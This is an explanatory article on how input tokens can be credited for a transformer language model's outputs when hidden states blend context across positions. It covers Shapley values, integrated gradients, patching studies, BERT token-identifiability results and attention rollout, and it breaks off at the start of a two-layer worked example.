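# Crediting input tokens when a model's internal representations already blend context

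## What does it mean to credit an input token when a model mixes words together?

Input attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt "The capital of France is" and the output "Paris", an attribution assigns a number to each token in the prompt, and most people would expect "France" to get a large one. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes from an interpretability research group, lists the usual purposes: finding out why a model produced a wrong word, and checking whether it relies on demographic cues where it should not.

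Most current language models are transformers, which move information between positions in the sequence from the first layer on. The vector at the word "is" may therefore carry a good deal of information about "France". A high attribution score at a position can refer either to the input word there or to the model's vector there, which may also carry information from other words.

### How a transformer mixes positions

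A transformer first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token. Every layer then keeps one vector for each position in the sequence. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$, also called a contextual representation, and $h_i^0$ is the embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as two additions to this vector. An attention step adds information from other positions. A feed-forward step, a small neural network that works on one position at a time, then adds its output. Adding to the old vector instead of replacing it is called a residual connection. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and computes the next token's probabilities from the logits.

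Only the attention step moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. Each head multiplies every hidden state by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value, and then compares the query of one position with the keys of the positions it may draw on. Leaving aside normalisation and positional encoding, as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) does, one head computes

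$$q_i = h_i^{\ell-1}W_Q, \qquad k_j = h_j^{\ell-1}W_K, \qquad u_j = h_j^{\ell-1}W_V,$$

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \Bigl(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,u_j\Bigr)W_O,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction is the softmax function. It turns the matches between query and keys into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Suppose that position 2 has a scaled match of 2 with position 1 and of 0 with itself. Its weights are then $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ on position 1 and 0.12 on itself. The head averages the value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the average by $W_O$, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state at position 2. The condition $j \le i$ holds for models that generate text, where a position draws only on itself and on what precedes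 it. BERT, an older model that many attribution studies used, has no such limit.

Two tokens are enough to show the consequence. Take a single head, leave out the feed-forward step, and write $M$ for the product $W_V W_O$. After layer 1 the hidden state at position 2 is

$$h_2^1 = h_2^0 + a_{21}\,h_1^0 M + a_{22}\,h_2^0 M.$$

The middle term comes from token 1. Layer 2 computes its queries, keys and values from vectors like this one, so a head in layer 2 that places nearly all its weight on position 2 also fetches part of token 1. Only layer 1's attention works on the tokens' own embeddings. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to a common way of reading attention diagrams, which treats the lines in the upper layers as joining words. Those lines join mixtures of words, and their measurements on BERT found strong mixing. The feed-forward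 step then passes the mixture through a nonlinear function, after which the vector no longer splits into one term per token.

The model also spreads information from other tokens unevenly. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites two findings from 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the hidden state at a full stop encodes summary information about the sentence before it, and Geva and colleagues found that models gather their knowledge about a named entity at the last token of its name. A full stop may therefore score highly because its hidden state carries information from the whole sentence.

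### Scores for a chosen output, relative to a reference

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as one score per input position for a single prediction, with a sign if the method separates tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. An analyst first has to choose which output to explain, usually the logit or probability of one next token, but sometimes the difference between two. If a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", the useful question is often why "are" got a higher logit than "is". Ferrando and colleagues describe contrastive attribution, which scores tokens by their effect on the gap between the two logits. Without this contrast, the scores also include the effects of everything that made a verb likely at that point.

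The analyst also needs a reference, because a contribution is always a comparison with something. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this reference a baseline. Given a function $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$, it defines an attribution as a list of $n$ numbers, the $i$-th being the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to $x'$. The paper uses a baseline because people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. Even for a simple function, two references can give different attributions without either being a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the function $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Against the reference (0, 0), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed gives each input 1/2. Against (1, 0), it gives 0 to the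 first input and 1 to the second, since only the second has changed.

The score that takes the least computation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a token's embedding changes very slightly. The gradient's length gives an unsigned score, and its dot product with the embedding gives a signed one. Gradients fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the only input receives no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

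Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, integrated gradients scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, $i$ runs over the coordinates of the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. The points along the line are blends of embeddings that correspond to no word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that ordinary text-generating models never learn in training to treat any particular embedding as "nothing here".

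Leave-one-out scores each token without calculus. The analyst removes one token, runs the model again and records the change, $F(x) - F(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the input without token $i$. Scoring all $n$ tokens in a prompt takes $n + 1$ runs. The scores need not add up to any particular value.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members. It needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule that fixes what the output is worth when only the tokens in the set $S$ are known, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Imagine adding the tokens one by one in some order and noting how much the worth rises at each addition. The Shapley value of a token is its average rise over all orders:

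$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only rule satisfying four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to $v(N)$. This is completeness under another name.
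- Symmetry: two tokens that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them receive equal scores.
- Dummy: a token that never adds anything receives 0.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the idea to single predictions. The exact calculation covers every subset of the input, over a million for 20 tokens, so they approximated it by sampling. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its popular name, SHAP. They showed that six existing methods explain a prediction as a sum of one effect per input. They also showed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores must reproduce the model's output, an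 absent input must receive 0, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

These uniqueness results hold for a given $v$, but they don't determine which $v$ to use. For a language model, choosing $v$ means deciding what to put in the prompt in place of a missing token.

### Two tokens, either of which is enough

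Suppose a prompt mentions both "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower", and either mention alone makes the model answer "France". If we treat each mention as a single token and score the output 1 for "France" and 0 for anything else, then $v$ is 0 for the empty set and 1 for each token alone and for both together.

When leave-one-out removes "Paris", the answer is still "France" because the prompt still mentions the tower, and when it removes the tower, the answer stays the same because of "Paris". Both tokens therefore score 0, even though either one is enough to produce the answer. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the logical expression "1 OR 1", which has the same structure, to argue that removing one input at a time can lead to serious errors when inputs are redundant.

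The Shapley value averages each token's contribution over the two possible orders. If "Paris" comes first, it raises the worth from 0 to 1 and the tower adds nothing. If the tower comes first, the roles swap. Each token therefore scores (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and the two scores add up to the full change of 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko get 1/8 each in their version, which uses the same model and input but measures the change from the average output over all possible inputs. The expression is true for three of the four possible inputs, so that average is 3/4 and the tokens share only the remaining 1/4.

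Leave-one-out's zeros are correct in that neither token was necessary. Leave-one-out also distinguishes two sufficient tokens from two necessary ones, which the Shapley value does not. If the rule changes so that the model answers "France" only when both mentions are present, leave-one-out gives each token 1 instead of 0, while the Shapley value still gives each 1/2.

Methods that satisfy completeness can also disagree with each other. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers, consider the input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to $x_1$, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

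### A token copied into another position

None of this has yet involved mixing. The following model adds it and nothing else. The prompt has two tokens, A at position 1 and B at position 2. Let $x_A$ be 1 when A is present and 0 when a neutral token stands in its place, and define $x_B$ in the same way. In layer 1 an attention head at position 2 puts all its weight on position 1 and copies A into a free coordinate of the hidden state. The residual connection keeps B in the other coordinate. After layer 1 the hidden states are

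$$h_1^1 = (x_A,\, 0), \qquad h_2^1 = (x_B,\, x_A).$$

The output $y$ is the second coordinate of $h_2^1$. With both tokens present, $y = 1$. An analyst can reset the tokens one at a time, or run layer 1 normally and then reset the hidden states one at a time.

| Reset to zero | Output afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0 | 1 |
| Token B | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden state at position 1 after layer 1 | 1 | 0 |
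| Hidden state at position 2 after layer 1 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring the tokens credits A, while scoring the hidden states credits position 2, where B stands. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give these same scores here, so a better method will not remove the conflict. Both results are correct, because the output depends on A in the prompt, and the model holds the information at position 2 when it produces the output. It is an error, however, to print the hidden-state scores above the words of the prompt, because the display then highlights B, which could be exchanged for any other token without changing the output.

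Trained models contain this kind of copying. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and identifies pairs of heads that continue repeated text. For example, if a passage contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, a head in layer 1 writes into the position of "Dursley" the information that "Mr" came before it. At the second "Mr", a head in layer 2 uses that information to attend to "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next token. The layer-2 attention weight on "Dursley" correctly shows what the head copies, but not that the head relied on the first "Mr" to locate it. The paper adds that gradients may also miss this role. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes in its attention scores barely change the softmax output, so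 the token that guided the head receives little credit.

Some current work explicitly scores positions. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses layer conductance, a gradient method for inner layers, and describes the result as the importance of the "slot" that a token occupies. The paper also analyzes its scores by part of speech. Findings about the slots above nouns apply to the nouns themselves only to the extent that those slots still represent them.

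### What mixing leaves intact

Each layer is a function of the one before, and the first is a function of the tokens, so the logits are a function of the tokens however much the layers blend their vectors. We can change a token, run the model again and compare the outputs, and the result is well defined for a model of any depth. Mixing does not make this experiment less meaningful, though we still have to choose how to change the token.

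Scores for hidden states, unlike token scores, depend on how the model computes its output. A second model could copy nothing in layer 1 and fetch A directly from position 1 in layer 2. It would give the same output as the first model for every prompt, so the token scores would still be 1 for A and 0 for B, but the credit after layer 1 would move from position 2 to position 1. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP meets this requirement, whereas DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backward through the network by special rules, do not. The requirement suits the question of what in the prompt produced an answer,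 but it would make little sense for research into how a model works, which aims to find the difference between two such networks.

Inner scores can still serve the question about the prompt, provided someone translates them back. For gradients the chain rule does this exactly:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j^1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_j^1}{\partial x_i}.$$

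In the copying model, the term for position 1 is 0 because the output ignores that hidden state. The term for position 2 is 1 × 1 because the output uses the copy and the copy came from A, so A receives all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold in general for the finite differences that DeepLIFT and similar methods use in place of gradients. A score that stops at an inner layer omits the second factor, so it does not assign credit to the input tokens.

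Internal mixing is therefore a problem for methods that assign credit using a model's internals, such as attention weights, but much less of a problem for methods that change the prompt. Methods that change the prompt have two other problems, which would remain even if the transformer were replaced by a lookup table from prompts to outputs. First, words are statistically dependent. "Francisco" usually follows "San", so a prompt with one of them removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output then partly reflects how unusual the prompt is. Second, the effects of tokens are not additive. In the example of "Paris" and the tower, either one was enough, and a single number per token cannot express that.

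## How much of a word remains in the hidden state at its position?

Brunner and colleagues used two tests to see how much of a word remains in BERT's hidden state at its position, and the results seem to conflict. A simple lookup could identify nearly every word from the vector at its position after the last layer, but by a gradient measure, the word supplied only about a tenth of the influence on that vector.

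### Identifying BERT's words from their hidden states

The experiments used BERT-Base, which has 12 layers, and 408 examples from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a collection of sentence pairs. The examples contain 21,723 tokens and have an average length of 58. For each layer $\ell$, Brunner and colleagues trained a map to recover the input embedding $h_i^0$ from the hidden state $h_i^\ell$ at the same position. They then found the input embedding in the same example that was closest to the map's output, and counted the token as identified if that embedding was its own. Random guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time.

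Up to layer 4, the lookup worked well without a trained map because the hidden states were still close to the embeddings. In deeper layers it needed the map. With a linear map and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, it identified 93% of the tokens from the last layer. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of the tokens in layers 11 and 12, so the way hidden states encode a word changes with depth.

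The test behind the 93% figure is easier than it may seem. The lookup chose among the tokens of one example, not the roughly 30,000 in BERT's vocabulary. BERT's input embeddings also include a position vector, so even a hidden state that retained only its position would have helped the lookup. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, since earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

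The residual connection partly explains the result. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) cites two 2021 studies which found that BERT's attention step adds little to a hidden state compared with what the residual connection carries over.

### The word's share by gradients

The second experiment, Hidden Token Attribution, measures how strongly each input token affects each hidden state. The contribution of token $i$ to the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $\ell$ is

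$$c_{ij}^{\ell} = \frac{\bigl\lVert \partial h_j^{\ell} / \partial h_i^{0} \bigr\rVert_2}{\sum_k \bigl\lVert \partial h_j^{\ell} / \partial h_k^{0} \bigr\rVert_2}.$$

The derivative is a matrix because the hidden state and the embedding are both vectors, and the norm reduces it to one positive number. Dividing each norm by the sum of the norms over all tokens makes the contributions to one hidden state add up to 1. A word's contribution to the hidden state at its own position is $c_{jj}^{\ell}$.

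A token's median share of the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. With 58 tokens, an equal division would give each one 1.7%, so even after layer 12 the median was about six times an equal share. In the first three layers, every token was the largest contributor to its own position. By layer 6, 18% of tokens no longer were, and in the last two layers the figure was 30%. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept larger shares than determiners, prepositions and pronouns. Most of the context came from nearby words, although distant ones gained influence in the later layers.

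### Why a small share can be enough to identify a word

In the copying model of the previous section, position 2 holds its own token B in one coordinate and a copy of token A in the other. Suppose the attention head multiplies the copy by 9, so that

$$h_2^1 = (x_B,\; 9x_A).$$

The derivatives with respect to B and A have lengths 1 and 9, so B's share of its own position is 10%. A lookup that reads the first coordinate still identifies B every time. Identification depends on whether a word's trace can be separated from the rest of the vector, and a vector with 768 coordinates, as in BERT-Base, has plenty of room for that. Brunner and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. In the last layer, 30% of tokens were no longer the largest contributor to their own position, but the lookup failed on only 7%, so many words remained identifiable even though another token contributed more.

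Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts to a text-generating model almost surely produce different hidden states at the last position. The squared distance between these hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some parameter settings separate the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and random initialisation has probability 0 of choosing parameters for which it is zero. The paper also proves that gradient descent does not move a model to such parameters. In about 5 billion comparisons between prompts, the researchers found no two with the same hidden state.

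The last hidden state therefore identifies the whole prompt in principle, even if the prompt has 1,000 tokens, which cannot all have large shares in one vector. Recoverability is much weaker than what Brunner and colleagues tested, because it does not guarantee that a linear map, or the model itself, can extract the word. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm uses the hidden states at all positions. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the stored vector, and it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error.

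### What a gradient share can and cannot mean

The 10.7% figure is not the proportion of a vector that "consists of" a word, because a word's share depends on where the model does its scaling. In the copying model, the head could copy A without multiplying it, and the next layer could instead multiply what it reads from that coordinate by 9. The outputs would stay the same for every prompt, but B's share would rise from 10% to 50%. A share also doesn't show what the model uses later. If the output depends only on the first coordinate, B is responsible for all of it, whatever its share.

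The shares have other limits that follow from the formula:

- They depend on the length of the input, because every additional token adds a term to the denominator. On a second dataset, with 11 tokens per example on average, Brunner and colleagues found somewhat larger shares and attributed the increase to the shorter sentences.
- They describe the effect of very small changes to an embedding, whereas replacing one word with another is a large change.
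- The norm discards direction. Two tokens may push a hidden state in opposite directions and cancel each other, and both will still have large shares.

Within these limits, the shares can rank tokens by their influence on one hidden state and show whether a word's relative influence falls from layer to layer on the same inputs. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) uses the same derivative for text-generating models, without dividing by the sum, and describes it as sensitivity to a small perturbation. The paper argues that these models' heavy attention to the first token limits this sensitivity and so protects them from mixing too much. Methods that split the hidden vector itself by source, covered in a later section, come closer to measuring a share in the ordinary sense.

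### Does the BERT picture hold for newer models?

BERT learned mainly to fill in masked words. Most current models are decoder-only and use the hidden state at a position to predict the next token, so preserving the current token there is less useful. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared both types by training linear classifiers to name a word's lexeme, its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), from the hidden state at the word's last token. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on English text at five depths, from the start of the model to its last layer.

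| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

BERT-Base scores 50.7% here, compared with 93% in the earlier experiment, mainly because these classifiers had to choose among all the lexemes in the data instead of the tokens in one example. The three newer models keep more of the word in the last layer than BERT does. Accuracy declines steadily across the layers of BERT and GPT-2, while in the newer models it reaches a low point in the first half or the middle, recovers somewhat and declines again. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern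 in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with classifiers that had to name the exact token.

Li and Subramani also ran a control in which they gave every word form a random label. In Llama-3-8B, the classifiers did at most 15 percentage points better on the real labels than on the random ones, which suggests that they had largely memorised individual word forms. This weakens the claim that the models have a general code for lexemes, but it matters less for whether the hidden state still contains the word, because a classifier can apply a memorised label only if that state still distinguishes the word form from others.

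In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer when their search considered enough candidates. The search recovered content words almost perfectly. Most failures came from frequent function words, which have many close neighbours among the embeddings and were therefore easy to confuse. The hidden states still contained the information needed to identify these words, since Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered every prompt in the same comparison.

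There is less evidence on what share of the hidden state still comes from the token's own embedding. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the hidden states of GPT-2 Medium into the embedding and everything the layers have added. The embedding's length stays at about 3.1, while the added part grows from 6.3 after an early layer to 9.7 near the end. By length alone, the embedding's share falls from 33% to 24%. But the two parts point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. If we take these averages at face value and instead project the embedding onto the complete hidden state, its share near the end is about −1% rather than 24%. The added part also includes what the feed-forward steps computed from the token itself, so it is not all context.

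The BERT findings on token identification therefore also hold for newer decoder-only models, with a dip in the middle layers and better preservation at the end. In GPT-2 Medium, context can also outweigh the original embedding from an early layer, but the model dates from 2019 and its figures cannot be compared with BERT's gradient shares. Decoder-only models also need separate figures for each position, because the first token has no preceding context and so has a gradient share of 100% in every layer. Some researchers regard the fading of the token as a defect. *TIDE* (2026) proposes an architecture that supplies the token's identity to every layer instead of only at the input.

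### Patching: finding where the information went

Classifiers show what a hidden state contains, but not whether the model uses it. Patching tests use by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". We run the first and store its hidden states. We then run the second, but at one position and one layer we overwrite the computed hidden state with the stored one, and let the rest of the computation continue. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run in this way. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied vector carried the information that distinguished the prompts. A common score is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

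$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{Italy}}}{y_{\text{France}} - y_{\text{Italy}}},$$

where $y$ may be the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Since the prompts differ in one token, repeating the test at every position and layer shows where the influence of that token sits at each depth. Patching says nothing about information that the two prompts share.

Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. They then restored hidden states from the undisturbed run, one at a time. Restoring the one in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points on average. By that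 layer, the hidden state at the last token held much of the information about the whole name that the model used to answer, which agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding in the previous section.

In later layers, the information moves to the end of the prompt. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how a Llama model adds a number to a weekday, month or hour. Patching showed that the number arrived at the last position in layer 15 and the result appeared there around layer 18. Beyond layers 15 to 17, replacing the hidden state at the original weekday's position no longer had any effect, although that position still corresponded to the same word. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), the last position of the prompt had the greatest influence on the answer. In one of its two tasks, the token there was an equals sign, which cannot explain why the answers differ because it ends every prompt.

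One position can also hold different information at different layers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched every text token at every layer in a model that answers questions about images. Patching changed the answer at only two tokens, a word for a shape and a later colon. Up to layer 15, patching the shape word transferred the question, so the model answered the other prompt's question about its own image. Around layer 20, the same patch transferred an intermediate pointer to the answer in 36% of cases. By layer 24, the pointer was at the colon, where patching transferred it in 79% of cases.

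### Words in several pieces

A hidden state loses its token's identity most sharply when the token is only a fragment of a longer word or name. For example, Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into four tokens, the last of which is "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to identify the current and preceding tokens. At the last token of multi-token words and names, accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model has replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole word.

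*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used patching to find where Llama2-7B combines a word's tokens. It paired two-token words that share the same second token, so any difference at the second position must come from the first. Replacing the attention output at that position in layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single replacement. The effect was about eight times larger than for ordinary pairs of words. Models can even assemble words from single letters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) split the input into characters and still recovered a large part of the usual word tokens from the hidden states, with recovery scores from 51.1 to 96.8 depending on the model and dataset. For a word like "northeastern", it makes little sense to credit "astern" separately, and a single score for the whole word is easier to interpret.

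### Punctuation and image patches as storage

Models also collect information at tokens that mean little by themselves. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges et al., 2023) found that models gather the sentiment of a phrase at punctuation marks and names. Removing the direction that encodes sentiment from all hidden states reduced a model's above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36%. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear classifiers identified the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the last-layer hidden state at its full stop.

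Models vary in how much they rely on such storage. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on punctuation positions in three models. In several layers of GPT-2, these positions were necessary and sufficient to preserve performance. This was far less true of DeepSeek and not true of Gemma, so a finding about punctuation in one model may not carry over to another. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and function words from prompts consistently lowered performance, and presents this as evidence that models store context at those tokens. Deletion is weaker evidence than patching, because it also removes grammatical information and produces unusual text.

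Vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and treat them as tokens, do something similar. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that large models use some patches from uniform background areas to store information about the whole image. The hidden states at these patches have unusually large norms. They contain less information than other hidden states about the patch's own position and pixels, but more about what the picture shows. When the researchers added a few extra tokens with no image content, called registers, the models used those instead, and the unusually large norms disappeared from the patches.

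Mixing causes problems for methods that explain image descriptions by scoring each patch's hidden state separately. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* that these methods can credit a single patch with evidence from a wider region, which fragments the attribution map. They average the maps from several resized or shifted versions of the image and subtract patterns that come from the preceding text. On one captioning dataset, this raised a score for overlap with the correct image regions from 39.1 to 44.5 for Qwen2-VL-2B.

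## Can attention weights be traced back to the input tokens?

The simplest attention-based token score is raw attention, which averages the last layer's weights over the heads and assigns each position's average to the input token at that position. The model already computes these weights, and they sum to 1. In the copying model of the first section, however, raw attention would credit B even when a later layer attends to position 2 to retrieve the copy of A. A token score therefore has to combine the last layer's weights with those of the layers below, because the lower layers determine what each position holds.

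### Many weightings give the same output

Raw attention has another weakness, even within a single head and without mixing, because different weights can give the same output. Suppose a head draws on three positions whose value vectors have one coordinate each: 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give the output 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The second position has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second, but the output is the same.

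Brunner and colleagues proved that every head has such alternatives once the text is long enough. Let $t_j = u_jW_O$ be the vector that position $j$ contributes per unit of attention weight, and let $T$ be the matrix with the $n$ vectors $t_j$ as its rows. A head with weights $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ then outputs $aT$. The proof has three steps:

- The value vectors $u_j$ have only $d_v$ coordinates, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$. If $n > d_v$, the vectors $z$ with $zT = 0$ form a space of at least $n - d_v$ dimensions, the left null space of $T$. For each of them, $(a + z)T = aT$.
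- The new weights $a + z$ must still sum to 1, so the entries of $z$ must sum to 0. This condition removes at most one dimension and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$.
- The new weights must not be negative. Softmax weights are always above 0, so a small enough multiple of $z$ satisfies this condition too.

Whenever $n > d_v + 1$, infinitely many attention weightings therefore give the same output. BERT-Base's heads have 64 dimensions, so with a text of 128 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions without changing the output. With 128-dimensional heads and a prompt of 10,000 tokens, there would be at least 9,871 such directions.

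The model's queries and keys determine exactly one set of weights for each prompt, so the weights are not arbitrary. But the proof shows that part of a weight may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues proposed removing that part by subtracting from $a$ its projection onto the left null space, and they call the remainder effective attention. In the three-position example, both weightings have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4), which does not sum to 1. Effective attention can also be negative.

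In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens if $T$ has full rank, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked at the separator, a special token that marks where a sentence ends. This peak disappears in effective attention, which supports researchers' earlier suspicion, based on gradients, that attention to the separator does nothing. However, effective attention still scores hidden states, not input tokens.

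Researchers had already argued about whether alternative weights discredit attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient scores, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treated the weights as independent of the network that computes them. They trained whole models that did produce alternative weights, but these weights did poorly in a diagnostic test, so they concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention. Their tests used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, not transformers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) compared original weights with adversarial ones, chosen to differ as much as possible. Where the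 predictions stayed close, the effective attention weights were also close, which suggests that much of the difference lay in the part of the weights that has no effect.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Both treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input tokens and the hidden states. An edge connects each hidden state to every position it draws on in the layer below.

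Attention weights alone would misstate the edges, because the residual connection also carries each position's old vector upward. Abnar and Zuidema simplify a layer to $h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + Wh^{\ell-1} = (W + I)h^{\ell-1}$, where $W$ is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rows of $W + I$ sum to 2, so they divide by 2:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

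Half of each new hidden state thus counts as coming from the same position, and half from attention.

Attention rollout reads the entries of $A$ as proportions. If position 3 takes 0.4 of its content from position 2, and position 2 took 0.5 of its own from token 1, then 0.2 of position 3 comes from token 1 by this path. Rollout adds up these products over all paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices of the $L$ layers:

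$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

Row $i$ of $R$ contains the token scores for the hidden state at position $i$ after the last layer, and each row sums to 1.

Attention flow treats the same entries as pipe capacities. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe must also share its capacity. For each token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest amount that can pass between that token and the chosen position. Abnar and Zuidema report that, for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, rollout takes on the order of $d \cdot n^2$ computation and flow takes on the order of $d^2 \cdot n^4$. Doubling a prompt's length therefore requires about 4 times as much computation for rollout and about 16 times as much for flow.

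### An example with two tokens and two layers

Take a model without a causal mask, so that each position can draw on both, with the attention matrices

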